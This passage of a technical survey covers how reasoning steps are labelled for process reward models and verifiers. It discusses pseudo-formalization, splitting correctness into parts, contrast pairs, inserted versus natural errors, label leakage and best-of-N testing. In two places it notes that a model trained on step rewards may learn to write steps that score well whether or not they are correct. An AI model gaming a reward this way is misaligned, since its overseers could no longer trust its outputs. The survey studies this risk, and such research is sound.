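Much research mathematics uses concepts that Lean's library does not yet define. For such proofs, Barkallah and colleagues propose *pseudo-formalization*, which borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps its content in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with

(premises, conclusion, proof of the conclusion).

The rewrite also records which modules use the conclusions of others, and these dependencies must not be circular. A module can inherit assumptions from one that contains it, so a lemma inside a section on vector spaces doesn't need to restate that section's assumptions.

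Next, a judge model checks each module separately. It receives the module's premises, conclusion and proof, plus the statements of any results the proof uses, and assumes those results are correct. A final model call collects the reported errors, drops trivial complaints, and matches the rest to passages in the original proof. The researchers can repeat the process several times and keep every error reported in any run.

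One olympiad solution showed early on that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. The judge caught the error when it had both statements side by side in a short module.

Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with asking the same model to judge the original text. On *Hard2Verify*, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but pseudo-formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, pseudo-formalization found more of the known errors and raised fewer objections that didn't match any of them. Both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

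On the 16 First Proof submissions described earlier, a single run found 66% of the errors the referees had identified, while direct judging found 54% at almost the same precision. There were only 24 errors in total, so the difference is about three errors.

The rewriting model can correct or alter an argument, just as a translator into Lean can. The researchers therefore have a model compare the rewrite with the original and fix any differences. Results on *Hard2Verify* were worse without this check. The process uses no formal checker, so the labels are still only a judge model's assessments.

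## Reasoning with no reference answer or exact checker

Mathematicians usually end up agreeing on whether a proof is valid, even if they disagree about how much detail it needs. But in law, medicine, science, policy and everyday argument, two careful people can know the same facts and still disagree about whether a reasoning step is correct. Researchers usually split correctness into narrower questions, such as whether a claim is true and whether a source supports it, which settles many labels but not all.

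### Why the earlier methods weaken

Rollout labels require a known final answer, and a question such as whether a city should close a street to cars has none. Solvers and proof assistants require exact premises. To check a step about negligence in Lean, someone would first have to turn "reasonable care" into a formal condition, and the two sides often disagree about what counts as reasonable care. Lean could then confirm only that the conclusion follows from one side's interpretation.

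Many inferences outside mathematics are also only probable, and a new fact can overturn them. In deductive logic, if p implies q, then p together with any further fact r still implies q. With probable inference, P(q | p) can be high while P(q | p and r) is low. Take the step "the test is positive, so the patient probably has the disease". Suppose the test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If half of the people who take the test have the disease, the chance that a person with a positive result has it is

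(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95.

If only 1% have the disease, the chance is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15.

The same sentence is a good inference in the first group and a bad one in the second, so a labeller who doesn't know how common the disease is can't tell whether the inference is good.

Comparing a trace with a reference solution is also less informative, because several routes may be acceptable. Two doctors, for example, can order different tests and both act reasonably. Whether a step is relevant also depends on the purpose of the argument. A drug's price matters to a health ministry deciding whether to fund it, but not to a doctor diagnosing a patient.

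People and judge models can still label such steps, but verifiers trained on mathematics don't transfer well to other subjects. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (*VersaPRM*, 2025) had a small model write 16 solutions to each of about 2,000 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They then chose an answer to each question by a vote weighted by a verifier's scores. Compared with an unweighted vote, a strong mathematics verifier raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics but by less than half a point in law, philosophy and history.

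Sun and colleagues found a similar drop on their science and logic problems. The best process reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but averaged 37.4 on the new problems, while the best general model fell from 83.4 to 63.8. The change of subject may not explain the whole drop, because the new solutions were also about twice as long. All these problems have known answers, which legal and political arguments often lack.

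### Splitting correctness into parts

A labeller can replace the question "is this step correct?" with four others:

1. Is each factual claim true?
2. Does the available source support it?
3. Does the inference follow?
4. Does the step leave out anything decisive?

A reasoning step can be correct in one sense but not in another. A claim may be true even if the source never mentions it, and an inference may be valid even if it starts from a false claim.

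Existing datasets cover different parts of this list. REVEAL, which Jacovi and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, contains human labels for steps in answers to open questions. According to *GRACE*, REVEAL has separate labels for whether the evidence supports a step and whether the step's logic is correct. Jacovi and colleagues searched for evidence after the models had answered, so a missing source may mean only that the search failed. *GRACE* instead supplies the text in advance and accepts only claims that the text states or implies.

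Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, label only factual errors. A step is wrong if it makes any claim that is false or unsupported by established medical knowledge. Labellers judge each step on its own. Repeating an earlier false claim is an error, but drawing a valid conditional conclusion from it is not.

Zeng and colleagues kept a single label but defined it in more detail. A judge model classed each step as good, OK or bad. A good step is correct, verifiable and relevant to the problem. A bad step is incorrect, unverifiable or irrelevant, and OK covers the cases in between. For training, they counted good and OK steps as correct, marked the first bad step as wrong and discarded everything after it. The final label doesn't show whether a step was incorrect, unverifiable or irrelevant.

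### A medical trace, question by question

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the question is which blood flow pattern is characteristic of leg veins on duplex Doppler, a kind of ultrasound scan. The options are monophasic, biphasic, triphasic and non-phasic. The reference answer is "monophasic", but the model answered "triphasic", a pattern typical of leg arteries in which blood moves forwards, briefly backwards and then forwards again with each heartbeat.

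The example has no source text, so suppose the model had also received this passage: "Flow in the leg veins is monophasic and varies with breathing. Triphasic flow is typical of arteries." The table applies the four questions to four of the model's seven steps, which are paraphrased.

| Step | True? | Supported by the passage? | Does it follow? | Anything decisive left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
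| 2. Duplex Doppler combines the Doppler effect with imaging to show blood flow. | yes | no | no inference | no |
| 4. Muscles, gravity and valves influence the flow, which gives it a pattern with phases. | contested | no | contested | contested |
| 5. The most common pattern in these veins is triphasic. | no | contradicted | no | yes, that this pattern is typical of arteries |
| 7. The answer is the option that matches the triphasic pattern in these veins. | no | contradicted | yes, from step 5 | no |

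Zhao and colleagues label steps 2 and 4 free of factual error and steps 5 and 7 wrong. *GRACE*'s rule would also reject step 2, because the passage doesn't describe the scan. Both labels for step 2 are correct, because Zhao and colleagues' rule tests whether a step is true, while *GRACE*'s tests whether the passage supports it.

Step 7 contains a valid inference from step 5, but it also repeats the false claim that these veins have triphasic flow. If the model had written "if the flow is triphasic, the answer is C", the step would have passed under Zhao and colleagues' rule.

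Step 4 is still contested after the split. Muscles, gravity and valves affect the flow, but the step omits breathing. The omission hardly matters in a general list of influences, but a strict labeller could call it decisive here because breathing is the main reason the flow varies at rest. Whether the flow has "phases" depends on how the reader interprets the word. Clinicians often call normal flow in leg veins phasic because it rises and falls with breathing, although the answer key lists it as monophasic.

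The study's labels came from a GPT model that had also seen the right answer. Two graduate students then split the checking, comparing individual claims with medical and biological references. They reviewed every trace with a wrong answer and a sample of about 400 steps from traces with right answers. In that sample, they found more than 95% of the labels accurate. This is good evidence that the factual labels are usable. But only one person reviewed each trace, so the study doesn't show how often two reviewers would agree.

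### Testing support and omissions

*GRACE*'s labels are fairly clean partly because its researchers removed many difficult questions. They started with two collections of questions that require combining facts from several passages and two collections of reasoning questions from exams. They then used a model to keep only the exam questions answerable from the supplied text, which removed 65% of one exam collection and 52% of the other. Many of the removed questions ask which new fact would weaken an argument. Lawyers and scientists often ask such questions, but checking whether the text supports an answer can't cover them because the new fact is not in the text.

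For the remaining questions, the researchers wanted error types that reflected how models actually fail. A judge model criticised a sample of steps in its own words and flagged more than 30,000. A program grouped these criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into eight types. Four concern evidence:

- a claim that the text does not support
- a claim that contradicts the text
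- a detail attached to the wrong person or thing
- a failure to notice or keep track of information in the text

The other four concern inference:

- reversing a logical or causal relation
- misreading what an argument claims
- breaking a rule stated in the text
- drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow

At least 98% of the errors on the exam questions were of the inference types, and at least 97% of the errors on the questions that combine passages were of the evidence types. Training data from only one kind of task would therefore contain very few of the errors common in the other.

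Omissions are harder to label than false claims. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied them in laboratory protocols, which a checker usually has to judge before anyone has run the experiment. They distinguish four kinds of error: the wrong action, the wrong object, an unsuitable parameter, and a *state error*, in which a step needs something that earlier steps have not provided. In one object error, a protocol for assembling a genome aligns the draft assembly with itself instead of with the sequencing data.

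Shao and colleagues allow for different routes to the same result, so differing from the reference protocol or leaving out an optional detail is not an error in itself. They also mark only the step that introduces an error, not the later steps it affects.

They trained a verifier on these labels and measured its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of its flags that were right and the share of wrong steps that it flagged. The verifier scored 76.9 across all steps. When it also had to name the kind of error, it scored 84.6 on action errors but only 60.0 on state errors, where preparation was missing. State errors were the hardest kind to detect, and the verifier found and correctly named 49% of them.

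A language model created the test errors by altering real protocols. The verifier was trained on errors made the same way, so it might do worse on mistakes that scientists make. Two reviewers with biological expertise independently checked the protocols that the researchers had collected themselves, but those from an existing dataset had no extra manual review. The labels also don't show whether a protocol works in the laboratory.

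### Faithful but wrong, correct but unfaithful

None of the four questions is about whether a step is faithful in the earlier sense of matching the model's own computation. *GRACE* uses "faithful" differently, for steps that the supplied text supports.

A faithful step can be wrong because a model can make a mistake and report it accurately. If the model in the medical trace chose "triphasic" because it took the flow in leg veins to be triphasic, step 5 is both faithful and false. An argument can also be sound but unfaithful, as described earlier, when the model writes it after finding its answer in some other way.

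In FaithCoT-Bench, described earlier, Shen and colleagues give an example of a right answer with an unfaithful trace. The question is what "coma" originally stood for. The model writes that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and kept that meaning in English, and correctly concludes that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators marked the last steps as unfaithful for supposedly overturning earlier reasoning without explanation. But the printed trace contains no obvious reversal, so the stated reason doesn't support the label, though the label may still be right.

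Shen and colleagues report high chance-corrected agreement between their two annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the subject). They measured it after the annotators had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. This agreement shows that the annotators came to read the visible signs the same way, but not that those signs match the model's computation.

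The unfaithfulness labels also overlap with judgments of validity, because a broken chain of reasoning is a logical defect whether or not it is also a sign of unfaithfulness. The annotators judged about 58% of the unfaithful traces to have a broken chain, such as a skipped or irrelevant step, and about 42% to justify an answer the model had already chosen.

Still, the correctness of the steps and the faithfulness of the trace are different properties. Shen and colleagues compared a judge that looked for errors in each step with one that assessed the faithfulness of the whole trace. The faithfulness judge usually matched the annotators better. On biomedical questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 score was 79.2, compared with 69.2 for the step judge. But on algebra problems answered by the same model, the step judge did slightly better, at 70.3 against 67.8.

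### Where labellers agree

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on agreement. It studies models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times. A step may contain a search, an answer, or reasoning alone, and a mistake can occur in any of these. In one case, a model confused Vernon Sewell with John Sewell, so its answer was about the wrong man.

The open model QwQ-32B labelled 109,664 steps as good or bad under six written rules. The rules cover mistaken identities, poor searches, faulty reasoning, unsupported answers, failure to recover from a bad search, and answering without a successful search. The default label is "bad", and a step that adds no new information gets it even if true.

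To check the labels, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 apply the same rules to 500 steps. It returned a valid label for 499.

| Kind of step | Steps compared | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning alone | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

The two models gave the same label to 28 of the 50 reasoning steps, close to the roughly 25 matches expected by chance, given the kappa of 0.12. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to how subjective it is to decide whether a thought adds new and useful information.

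The result is important, but both labellers were models, so it doesn't show that people would disagree as often. With only 50 steps, a rough 95% interval for kappa runs from −0.15 to 0.4. Agreement on reasoning was probably lower than on searches, but the exact value is very uncertain.

The rules also mix validity with usefulness. Two models could agree that a thought is accurate and follows from the retrieved text, yet label it differently because they disagree about whether it helps. The low kappa therefore doesn't show that the models disagreed about logic.

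The labelling prompt includes the correct answer, which makes high agreement on answers less impressive. If Opus also received it, both models could compare each answer with it, and agreement would be highest where there was a reference to check against.

Kappa across all steps was 0.61, but this overall figure doesn't show the problem with reasoning. The problem matters little for the project itself, because only 547 of its 109,664 steps consist of reasoning alone, but most steps in a legal opinion or a policy argument would.

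The researchers also labelled the steps of 50 traces by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of them. This doesn't settle the question either, because traces average 3.5 steps and a typical sample of 50 would contain about one step that consists only of reasoning.

Labels like these can still be useful for training. Kim and colleagues compared two versions of their model, one trained with the step labels and one trained only on final answers. Of the correct answers, 26.8% from the first version had a flawed earlier step, compared with 40.3% from the second. But QwQ-32B judged these steps under the same rules it had used to label the training steps, so the first version may partly have learned to write steps that QwQ-32B accepts.

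### What to do with contested steps

The simplest policy is to keep only the steps on which labellers agree. This removes many doubtful labels, and a verifier or probe needs clear examples. Sun and colleagues used a version of this policy, discarding solutions on which no two of their three annotators agreed. *GRACE* built most of its training set from traces on which three judge models agreed.

Agreement between two models is good evidence that a label is correct only if it is well above chance. If Kim and colleagues had kept only the steps on which the two models agreed, 28 reasoning steps would have remained, about as many as the models would agree on by chance. Filtering would have made the labels for those steps look cleaner without making them much more reliable. It would also have removed 44% of the reasoning steps but only 9% of the answers.

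Filtering by model agreement can also discard steps that have a clear label. *GRACE* built its test set from traces on which the judge models disagreed, and had two people label each one independently. The annotators could first reject traces unsuitable for the task. On the 2,044 steps that remained, kappa was 0.82 for whether the text supports the step, so these steps evidently had a right label despite the models' disagreement.

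Another policy is to record how the judgements were distributed. If three of five lawyers think that a precedent applies and two do not, a label of 0.6 records the split, which a majority vote would lose. *GRACE* did something similar with three judge models, recording whether all three agreed, two agreed, or the result was disputed.

This approach needs many labellers. If lawyers in general are evenly split on a step, a panel of five will still divide 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time, making the step look much less disputed than it is. A fraction also doesn't show why people disagreed. In the positive test example, half of the labellers might assume that the disease is common and half that it is rare. The right response is to tell them how common it is, not to record 0.5. Distributions are therefore most useful when each labeller also gives a reason.

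Written rubrics are meant to prevent such disagreements. *GRACE* provides some of the best evidence that they help. Two judge models scored 77.5 and 74.6 at finding unsupported steps when given the list of error types, and 68.8 and 68.7 without it.

Zeng and colleagues saw a much larger change. They checked by hand 30 solutions that their judge had labelled correct and 60 that it had labelled wrong, and agreed with 83% and 70% of the verdicts, respectively. When they removed the right answer and the definitions of good, OK and bad steps from the prompt, agreement fell to 7% and 62%. The drop to 7% implies that the judge now rejected most of the sound solutions. Because they removed both at once, the missing definitions may account for only part of the fall.

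Kim and colleagues' results show that rubrics have limits, since both models had the same six rules and still disagreed about reasoning. A rubric works best when labellers can check its criteria, such as whether a passage contains a claim. The question "Does this add useful information?" doesn't specify what the information should be useful for. An arbitrary rule can also produce agreement. If a rubric counts every restatement as bad, labellers may agree on the label, but a true restatement still doesn't belong in a set of false statements.

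A more sceptical position is that some steps have no ground truth. This is most plausible when a step weighs values, as in "the gain in safety justifies the loss of privacy". Two people can accept every fact and inference behind this step and still weigh safety and privacy differently. Labelling it "correct" or "incorrect" would mostly reflect the labeller's own values.

Disagreement alone does not prove that a step has no right label, as *GRACE*'s human labels show. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should give the labellers the same facts, state the purpose of the argument and the standard of proof, and ask the four questions separately. For example, "The defendant probably knew about the fault" can be right on the balance of probabilities but insufficient for a criminal conviction. If well-informed people still disagree after reading one another's reasons, "contested" is a more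 accurate label than "correct" or "incorrect".

A researcher who needs false statements for a probe can leave contested steps out of both the true and false classes, and use only factual claims that reliable sources contradict as the false statements. The resulting dataset is narrower and would not test whether a model recognises a weak legal or moral argument. To cover those arguments, a project has to keep the contested steps, with the separate answers and the reasons for each.

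## Building contrast sets and checking their quality

A *contrast pair* is a correct step and an incorrect step that are otherwise as similar as possible. If they are well matched, a verifier or probe can't use problem difficulty or text length to tell them apart. No pairing method matches everything, and the closest matches usually rely on errors that no model actually made.

### Ways to pair steps

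| Pair | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two continuations of one prefix | Problem, earlier steps, position in the trace | Wording, length, method |
| A correct step and an edited copy | All of the above and most of the wording | Traces of the edit, and whether a model would make such an error |
| Steps from different traces | Only what the researcher deliberately matches | Everything else |

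In the first phase of PRM800K, people judged several proposals for the same next step, which makes it a natural source of paired continuations. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) formed about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K's 800,000 labels. The number is small because a prefix is usable only if it has both a correct and an incorrect continuation.

To get more pairs, they took steps from later in the same trace and treated them as incorrect continuations of the current prefix. In the running example, "the total is 98" would count as incorrect right after step 1, because nothing in the trace supports it yet. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs. These steps can help train a verifier to detect conclusions that come too early, but many of them are true, so they don't belong in a set of false statements.

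Steps from different traces are the easiest to collect, since any labelled dataset contains them, but they are also the easiest to tell apart for the wrong reasons, such as the difficulty of the problem. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a step from another problem is often too easy to reject because it is irrelevant to the current one. Researchers who use different traces should at least match the problem, the position of the step and the model that wrote it.

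### A pair from the running example

Step 3 of the running example is "I have counted no number twice, so the total is 63 + 50 = 113." A correct alternative is "I have counted 15 twice, so the total is 63 + 50 − 15 = 98." Both steps follow the same two sums, but the correct one is longer and contains a subtraction. With many pairs like this, a classifier could learn to label longer steps as correct.

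The statements match more closely if they contain only the disputed claim. "I have counted no number twice" is false, and "I have counted one number twice" is true. They differ by a single word, but a classifier might learn to associate "no" with false statements. Adding a second problem that reverses the labels fixes this. If the range is 1 to 14 instead of 1 to 20, the multiples of 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the multiples of 5 are 5 and 10. The lists don't overlap, so the first statement is now true and the second is false.

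| Statement | Range 1 to 20 | Range 1 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| "I have counted no number twice." | false | true |
| "I have counted one number twice." | true | false |

Each sentence is now true once and false once, so only the lists in the prefix can determine the label. The text should also stop at step 3, because the "Wait" in step 4 would reveal that something was wrong.

This design works for claims that a small edit can reverse. It is harder to use when a step lacks a justification, because adding one usually makes the step longer.

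### Inserting errors with a model

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by taking fully correct solutions from PRM800K and having GPT-4o rewrite each one to include a specified kind of error. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels in nine categories, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions, false claims made with great confidence, and theorems applied where they don't hold. One small category contains only correct solutions, to test whether verifiers accept different routes to the same answer.

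Five volunteers checked 10% of the items and found that over 92% of the edits were correct. If that sample is representative, up to about 500 items could have a faulty edit. The volunteers also judged whether each edited version differed from its original, so they probably knew where to look for the error. Their check doesn't show how easily a reader would find the error without that help.

Two of the nine categories, redundant steps and circular reasoning, make up about a quarter of the items. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps don't affect correctness. A contrast set meant to contain false statements would be better without these two categories.

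Newer results also suggest that the labels limit what PRMBench can measure. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, four commercial models from 2026 located the first error in only 47% to 49% of the items, while the small, untrained Qwen3-4B located it in 42.5%. The same commercial models beat Qwen3-4B by 27 to 32 points on human-graded olympiad proofs. The models were asked only which steps were correct, so a model that accepted a true but redundant step would have lost credit. That can't explain all the failures, and faulty edits may account for some of the rest.

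### Inserting errors with a program

An edit can also leave the rest of the trace inconsistent with the changed step. Suppose someone changes the second sum in the running example from 50 to 55 but leaves the total at 113. A verifier could then find the error by noticing that the numbers no longer match, without adding up the multiples of 5. To avoid this, the editor has to recompute the later steps, so that the total becomes 118 and the corrected total becomes 103.

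Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, automated this for logic problems:

1. A program builds a chain of deductions, and a prover confirms that each one follows.
2. The program chooses a step and inserts an error that suits the logical rule used there.
3. The prover checks whether the new conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. If it does, the program discards the example.
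4. The program recomputes every later step as if the false conclusion were true.
5. The program's output becomes two written traces that share the same names, background and vocabulary.

In one example, a rule requires exactly one of two statements about a person called London to be true. The earlier steps show that the first is false, so the second, that London learned to navigate by sound, must be true. The altered trace treats the rule as if both statements had to be true or false together, and concludes that London did not learn to navigate by sound.

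The check in the third step is a great advantage over PRMBench, where people reviewed only a sample of the edits. But for errors in the structure of an argument, Chi and Wang replace it with a check on the order and direction of the deductions, because the conclusion may still be true. In an example about a baker, the altered trace skips a fact that the argument needs but reaches the same true conclusion as the original. About a fifth of the 20,000 training examples have structural errors like this, and those examples too are unsuitable as false statements.

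The errors also cover a narrow range, with just over half confusing "and", "or" and "exactly one of". Training Llama 3.1 8B on all 20,000 examples raised its average ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2. This shows some transfer to ordinary mathematics, but the score is still very low.

### Natural or inserted errors

An inserted error has a known location and type, and a correct version already exists. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models reason about software vulnerabilities, uses such errors to test a judge. It first checks that its categories of error occur in real model reasoning, then inserts errors of those kinds into valid records.

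*Hard2Verify* uses only natural errors, meaning those that models made while trying to solve a problem. It argues that PRMBench's inserted errors may not resemble natural ones.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) supports this objection. The researchers trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an announcement of the mistake and the correct step. To test a model, they cut off a solution just after its first error and recorded whether the model's next line announced a mistake.

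Gemma 3 recognised 83% of inserted errors in multiplication but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of natural ones. Yet the inserted errors looked realistic. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural multiplication errors per model and generated 10,000 inserted errors for the same step as each one. In at least 95% of cases, the inserted errors included an exact copy of the natural error.

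The wording of the errors therefore can't explain Gemma's failure. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the context in which natural errors occur. A plausible reason is that inserted errors stand out because they are placed at random steps, where the model gave the correct line a high probability, whereas natural errors occur where the model gave the wrong line a high probability. The gap may be smaller for a large verifier that checks another model's work, because these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were correcting their own kind of mistake.

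Inserted errors are still useful for training and for finding which kinds of error a verifier misses. But a test set should contain natural errors, preferably from the model whose traces the verifier will judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, also recommends testing on that model's output, because a verifier's mistakes change as the model improves.

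A judge's overall score also depends on the mix of errors in the set. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted errors into reasoning about images and tested six models as judges. Depending on the model, the judges caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. A judge that catches 90% of contradictions and 50% of omissions would score 82% on a set in which four fifths of the errors are contradictions and the rest are omissions, but 58% if those proportions were reversed. Scores should therefore be reported separately for each kind of error.

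### How labels leak

A label *leaks* when something other than correctness predicts it. The most obvious leak is wording that identifies the error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed incorrect proofs whose first failing step contained phrases such as "unjustified", "invalid" or "does not follow". This filter removed 55.2% of the incorrect proofs from an earlier version of their pipeline (the "joint procedure"), but only 2.3% from the current version, in which the model writing the proofs gets no feedback from Lean. Changing how the model wrote the proofs did far more to reduce the leak than any filter could, because a filter catches only the phrases on its list.

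They also made the model rewrite any attempt that used words such as "Lean", "tactic" or "compiler", which would have revealed that the prose came with code.

Filtering can itself leak the label. The filter for announced errors applied only to incorrect proofs, so a word like "invalid" may still appear in a correct proof but never in a first failing step. A verifier could learn to treat the word as a sign that the step is correct. This is probably a minor problem here because only 2.3% of the proofs were affected, but applying the same filter to both classes is safer.

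Length can also reveal which trace is correct. In Chi and Wang's example about the baker, the correct trace has seven steps and the altered one has six, because the error is a missing step. A classifier could label this pair by counting steps, regardless of what they say.

Position is another common cue:

- In PRMBench, errors are most frequent at step 5.
- In *AudioProcessBench*, first errors cluster around steps 2 and 3 and become much rarer after step 4.
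- In *Hard2Verify*, errors tend to occur in the middle of a solution.

The labelling convention can make this worse. If every step after the first error counts as wrong, the last step of every flawed trace is labelled wrong, whatever it contains. Pairs that share a prefix avoid this problem because both steps are in the same position.

### Checks before using a contrast set

A sensible order for the checks is:

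1. Split the data by problem.
2. Remove duplicates.
3. Train simple classifiers that see only length, position or wording.
4. Audit a blind sample from each class.
5. Report accuracy on correct and incorrect steps separately.

Splitting by problem puts all the steps, traces and edited copies from one problem into the same part of the data. Otherwise a verifier could learn during training that the answer to the running example is 98 and use this to reject step 3 in the test. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues treated theorems that differ only in their names as one theorem and kept each group of related theorems together.

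Splitting data into training and test sets has to account for where the material came from. Song and colleagues took the correct solutions for PRMBench from both the training and test parts of PRM800K, so the training data for a verifier trained on PRM800K may include the original solutions and their labels. Zhang and colleagues removed PRM800K samples that duplicated their test data.

The simple classifiers show how accurate a method can be without judging the reasoning. If the two classes are equally large and length alone gives 70% accuracy, a verifier's 75% is weak evidence that it judges the reasoning. Probes need the same comparison. Another useful baseline is a classifier that is given only the step, without the problem or the earlier steps. It should do no better than chance on "I have counted no number twice", but it may legitimately do better on steps like "2³ = 9", which are false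 in any context.

Auditors should see neither the label nor the original version of an edited step. They should also sample each class separately, because labels can be much less accurate in one class than in another, as the audit of LeanPRM showed. If 30 sampled steps contain no wrong labels, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is still almost 10%. With 100 steps, it is 3%.

An audit of model-generated labels also has to measure how often human reviewers agree with those labels, which matters more than how often they agree with each other. For *AudioProcessBench*, two people independently reviewed 200 traces on which two judge models had agreed completely. They agreed with each other on more than 95% of the error positions, which is reassuring but doesn't measure their agreement with the models.

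Audits can change a test set even after researchers have started using it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that in 30 of the 100 incorrect proofs in their benchmark, the first failure came from the formal code, not the mathematics. They replaced all 30 and retested every system on the new items.

The table shows why accuracy should be measured separately for correct and incorrect steps. The first two columns of figures are PRMBench results that Agrawal and colleagues collected. The other two can be calculated from them, since about 16% of PRMBench's steps are wrong.

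| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 100% | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58% | 84% |
| Zhang's team's 7B verifier | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63% | 85% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 71% | 79% |

ReasonEval has higher accuracy than GPT-4o across all steps, even though it does no better than a verifier that accepts every step. Balanced accuracy corrects this, but the verifier from Zhang's team, which misses most errors, gets the same score as GenPRM, which rejects almost half of the correct steps. Separate accuracy figures for correct and incorrect steps are needed to show which kind of mistake to expect from each verifier.

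### When errors are rare

Contrast sets usually contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, but real traces rarely do. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 steps in a collection are wrong, and a labeller catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones. The labeller flags 60 wrong steps and 90 correct ones, so only 40% of its 150 flags are right.

In general, if w is the share of steps that are wrong, c the share of wrong steps that the labeller catches, and f the share of correct steps that it wrongly flags,

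share of flags that are right = wc / (wc + (1 − w)f).

On a balanced contrast set, where w = 0.5, the same labeller's flags would be right 86% of the time. The next table applies the formula to datasets from this and earlier sections, still with c = 0.6 and f = 0.1. Real labellers' rates would differ between datasets, so the table shows only the effect of how common errors are.

| Dataset | Steps that are wrong | Flags that would be right |
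|---|---|---|
| Filtered arithmetic traces from Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% | 7% |
| PRMBench | 16% | 53% |
| PRM800K | 27% | 69% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 42% | 81% |

The labeller's "correct" labels are much more reliable. In the example with 1,000 steps, it accepts 850, and only 40 of those are wrong. Researchers can therefore often use the steps it labels correct directly, but they need a second check on those it labels incorrect.

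Suppose a second labeller has the same success rates and makes its mistakes independently. Keeping only the steps that both flag leaves 36 wrong steps and 9 correct ones, so 80% of the remaining flags are right. However, this discards 64 of the 100 wrong steps. The gain in accuracy will also be smaller if both labellers misjudge the same steps.

### Why choosing the best answer is a poor test

In best-of-N selection, a verifier picks one of N solutions and is scored on whether its final answer is correct. This is a poor test of step labels. It ranked Zhang and colleagues' three sources of labels in the opposite order from ProcessBench.

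The test ignores false steps when the final answer is right, so it can give a better verifier a lower score. Suppose one attempt is the running example, which reaches the right answer despite its false step 3, and another makes a subtle slip and ends in the wrong answer, 88. A verifier that marks down the running example for step 3 but misses the slip would choose the second attempt. A verifier that misses both errors might choose the running example and score higher.

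Agrawal and colleagues derive a formula that shows what the test does reward. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and a share α of the incorrect ones, then picks at random from those it accepted. If a share p of all solutions are correct, then as N grows, the chance of picking a correct one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, the limit is 68%. With p = 0.8, it is 95%, so the same verifier looks much better on easier problems. When the test checks only final answers, "correct" in this formula means a solution with the right answer. Accepting flawed solutions with right answers therefore doesn't raise a verifier's α, and the test doesn't penalize it.

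The test may also reward verifiers for judging answers instead of steps. Zhang and colleagues examined several open process reward models and found that four gave their lowest step score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step, these verifiers often depend on the final answer, much like a verifier trained on outcome labels.

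Best-of-eight scores are also too close together to separate verifiers well. Song and colleagues tested seven verifiers on both PRMBench and best-of-eight selection. The verifiers' PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5, but their best-of-eight averages ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, where 0 means no relation. A verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd labels had the lowest PRMBench score and the second-highest best-of-eight average.

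The two kinds of test sometimes agree. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the Math-Shepherd labels came last on both, and the team's own released verifier beat the other 7-billion-parameter models on both. So although best-of-N results are unreliable evidence about step labels, they don't consistently reverse the ranking.

Chi and Wang's main evidence is that training on inserted errors raised Llama's average best-of-eight accuracy on logic problems from 52.8% to 59.1%. That gain shows that the verifier is better at choosing answers, but its ProcessBench score of 19.2 is more relevant to whether it can find errors.

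Best-of-N is a better test when researchers use human grades for the whole chosen solution instead of checking its answer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did this with olympiad proofs.

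## Training models on step labels

Researchers use step labels to train both verifiers and the models that write the reasoning. Training a verifier is a fairly ordinary classification problem. Rewarding a model for its own steps is riskier, because the model may learn to write steps that score well whether or not they are correct.

### Verifiers that give scores

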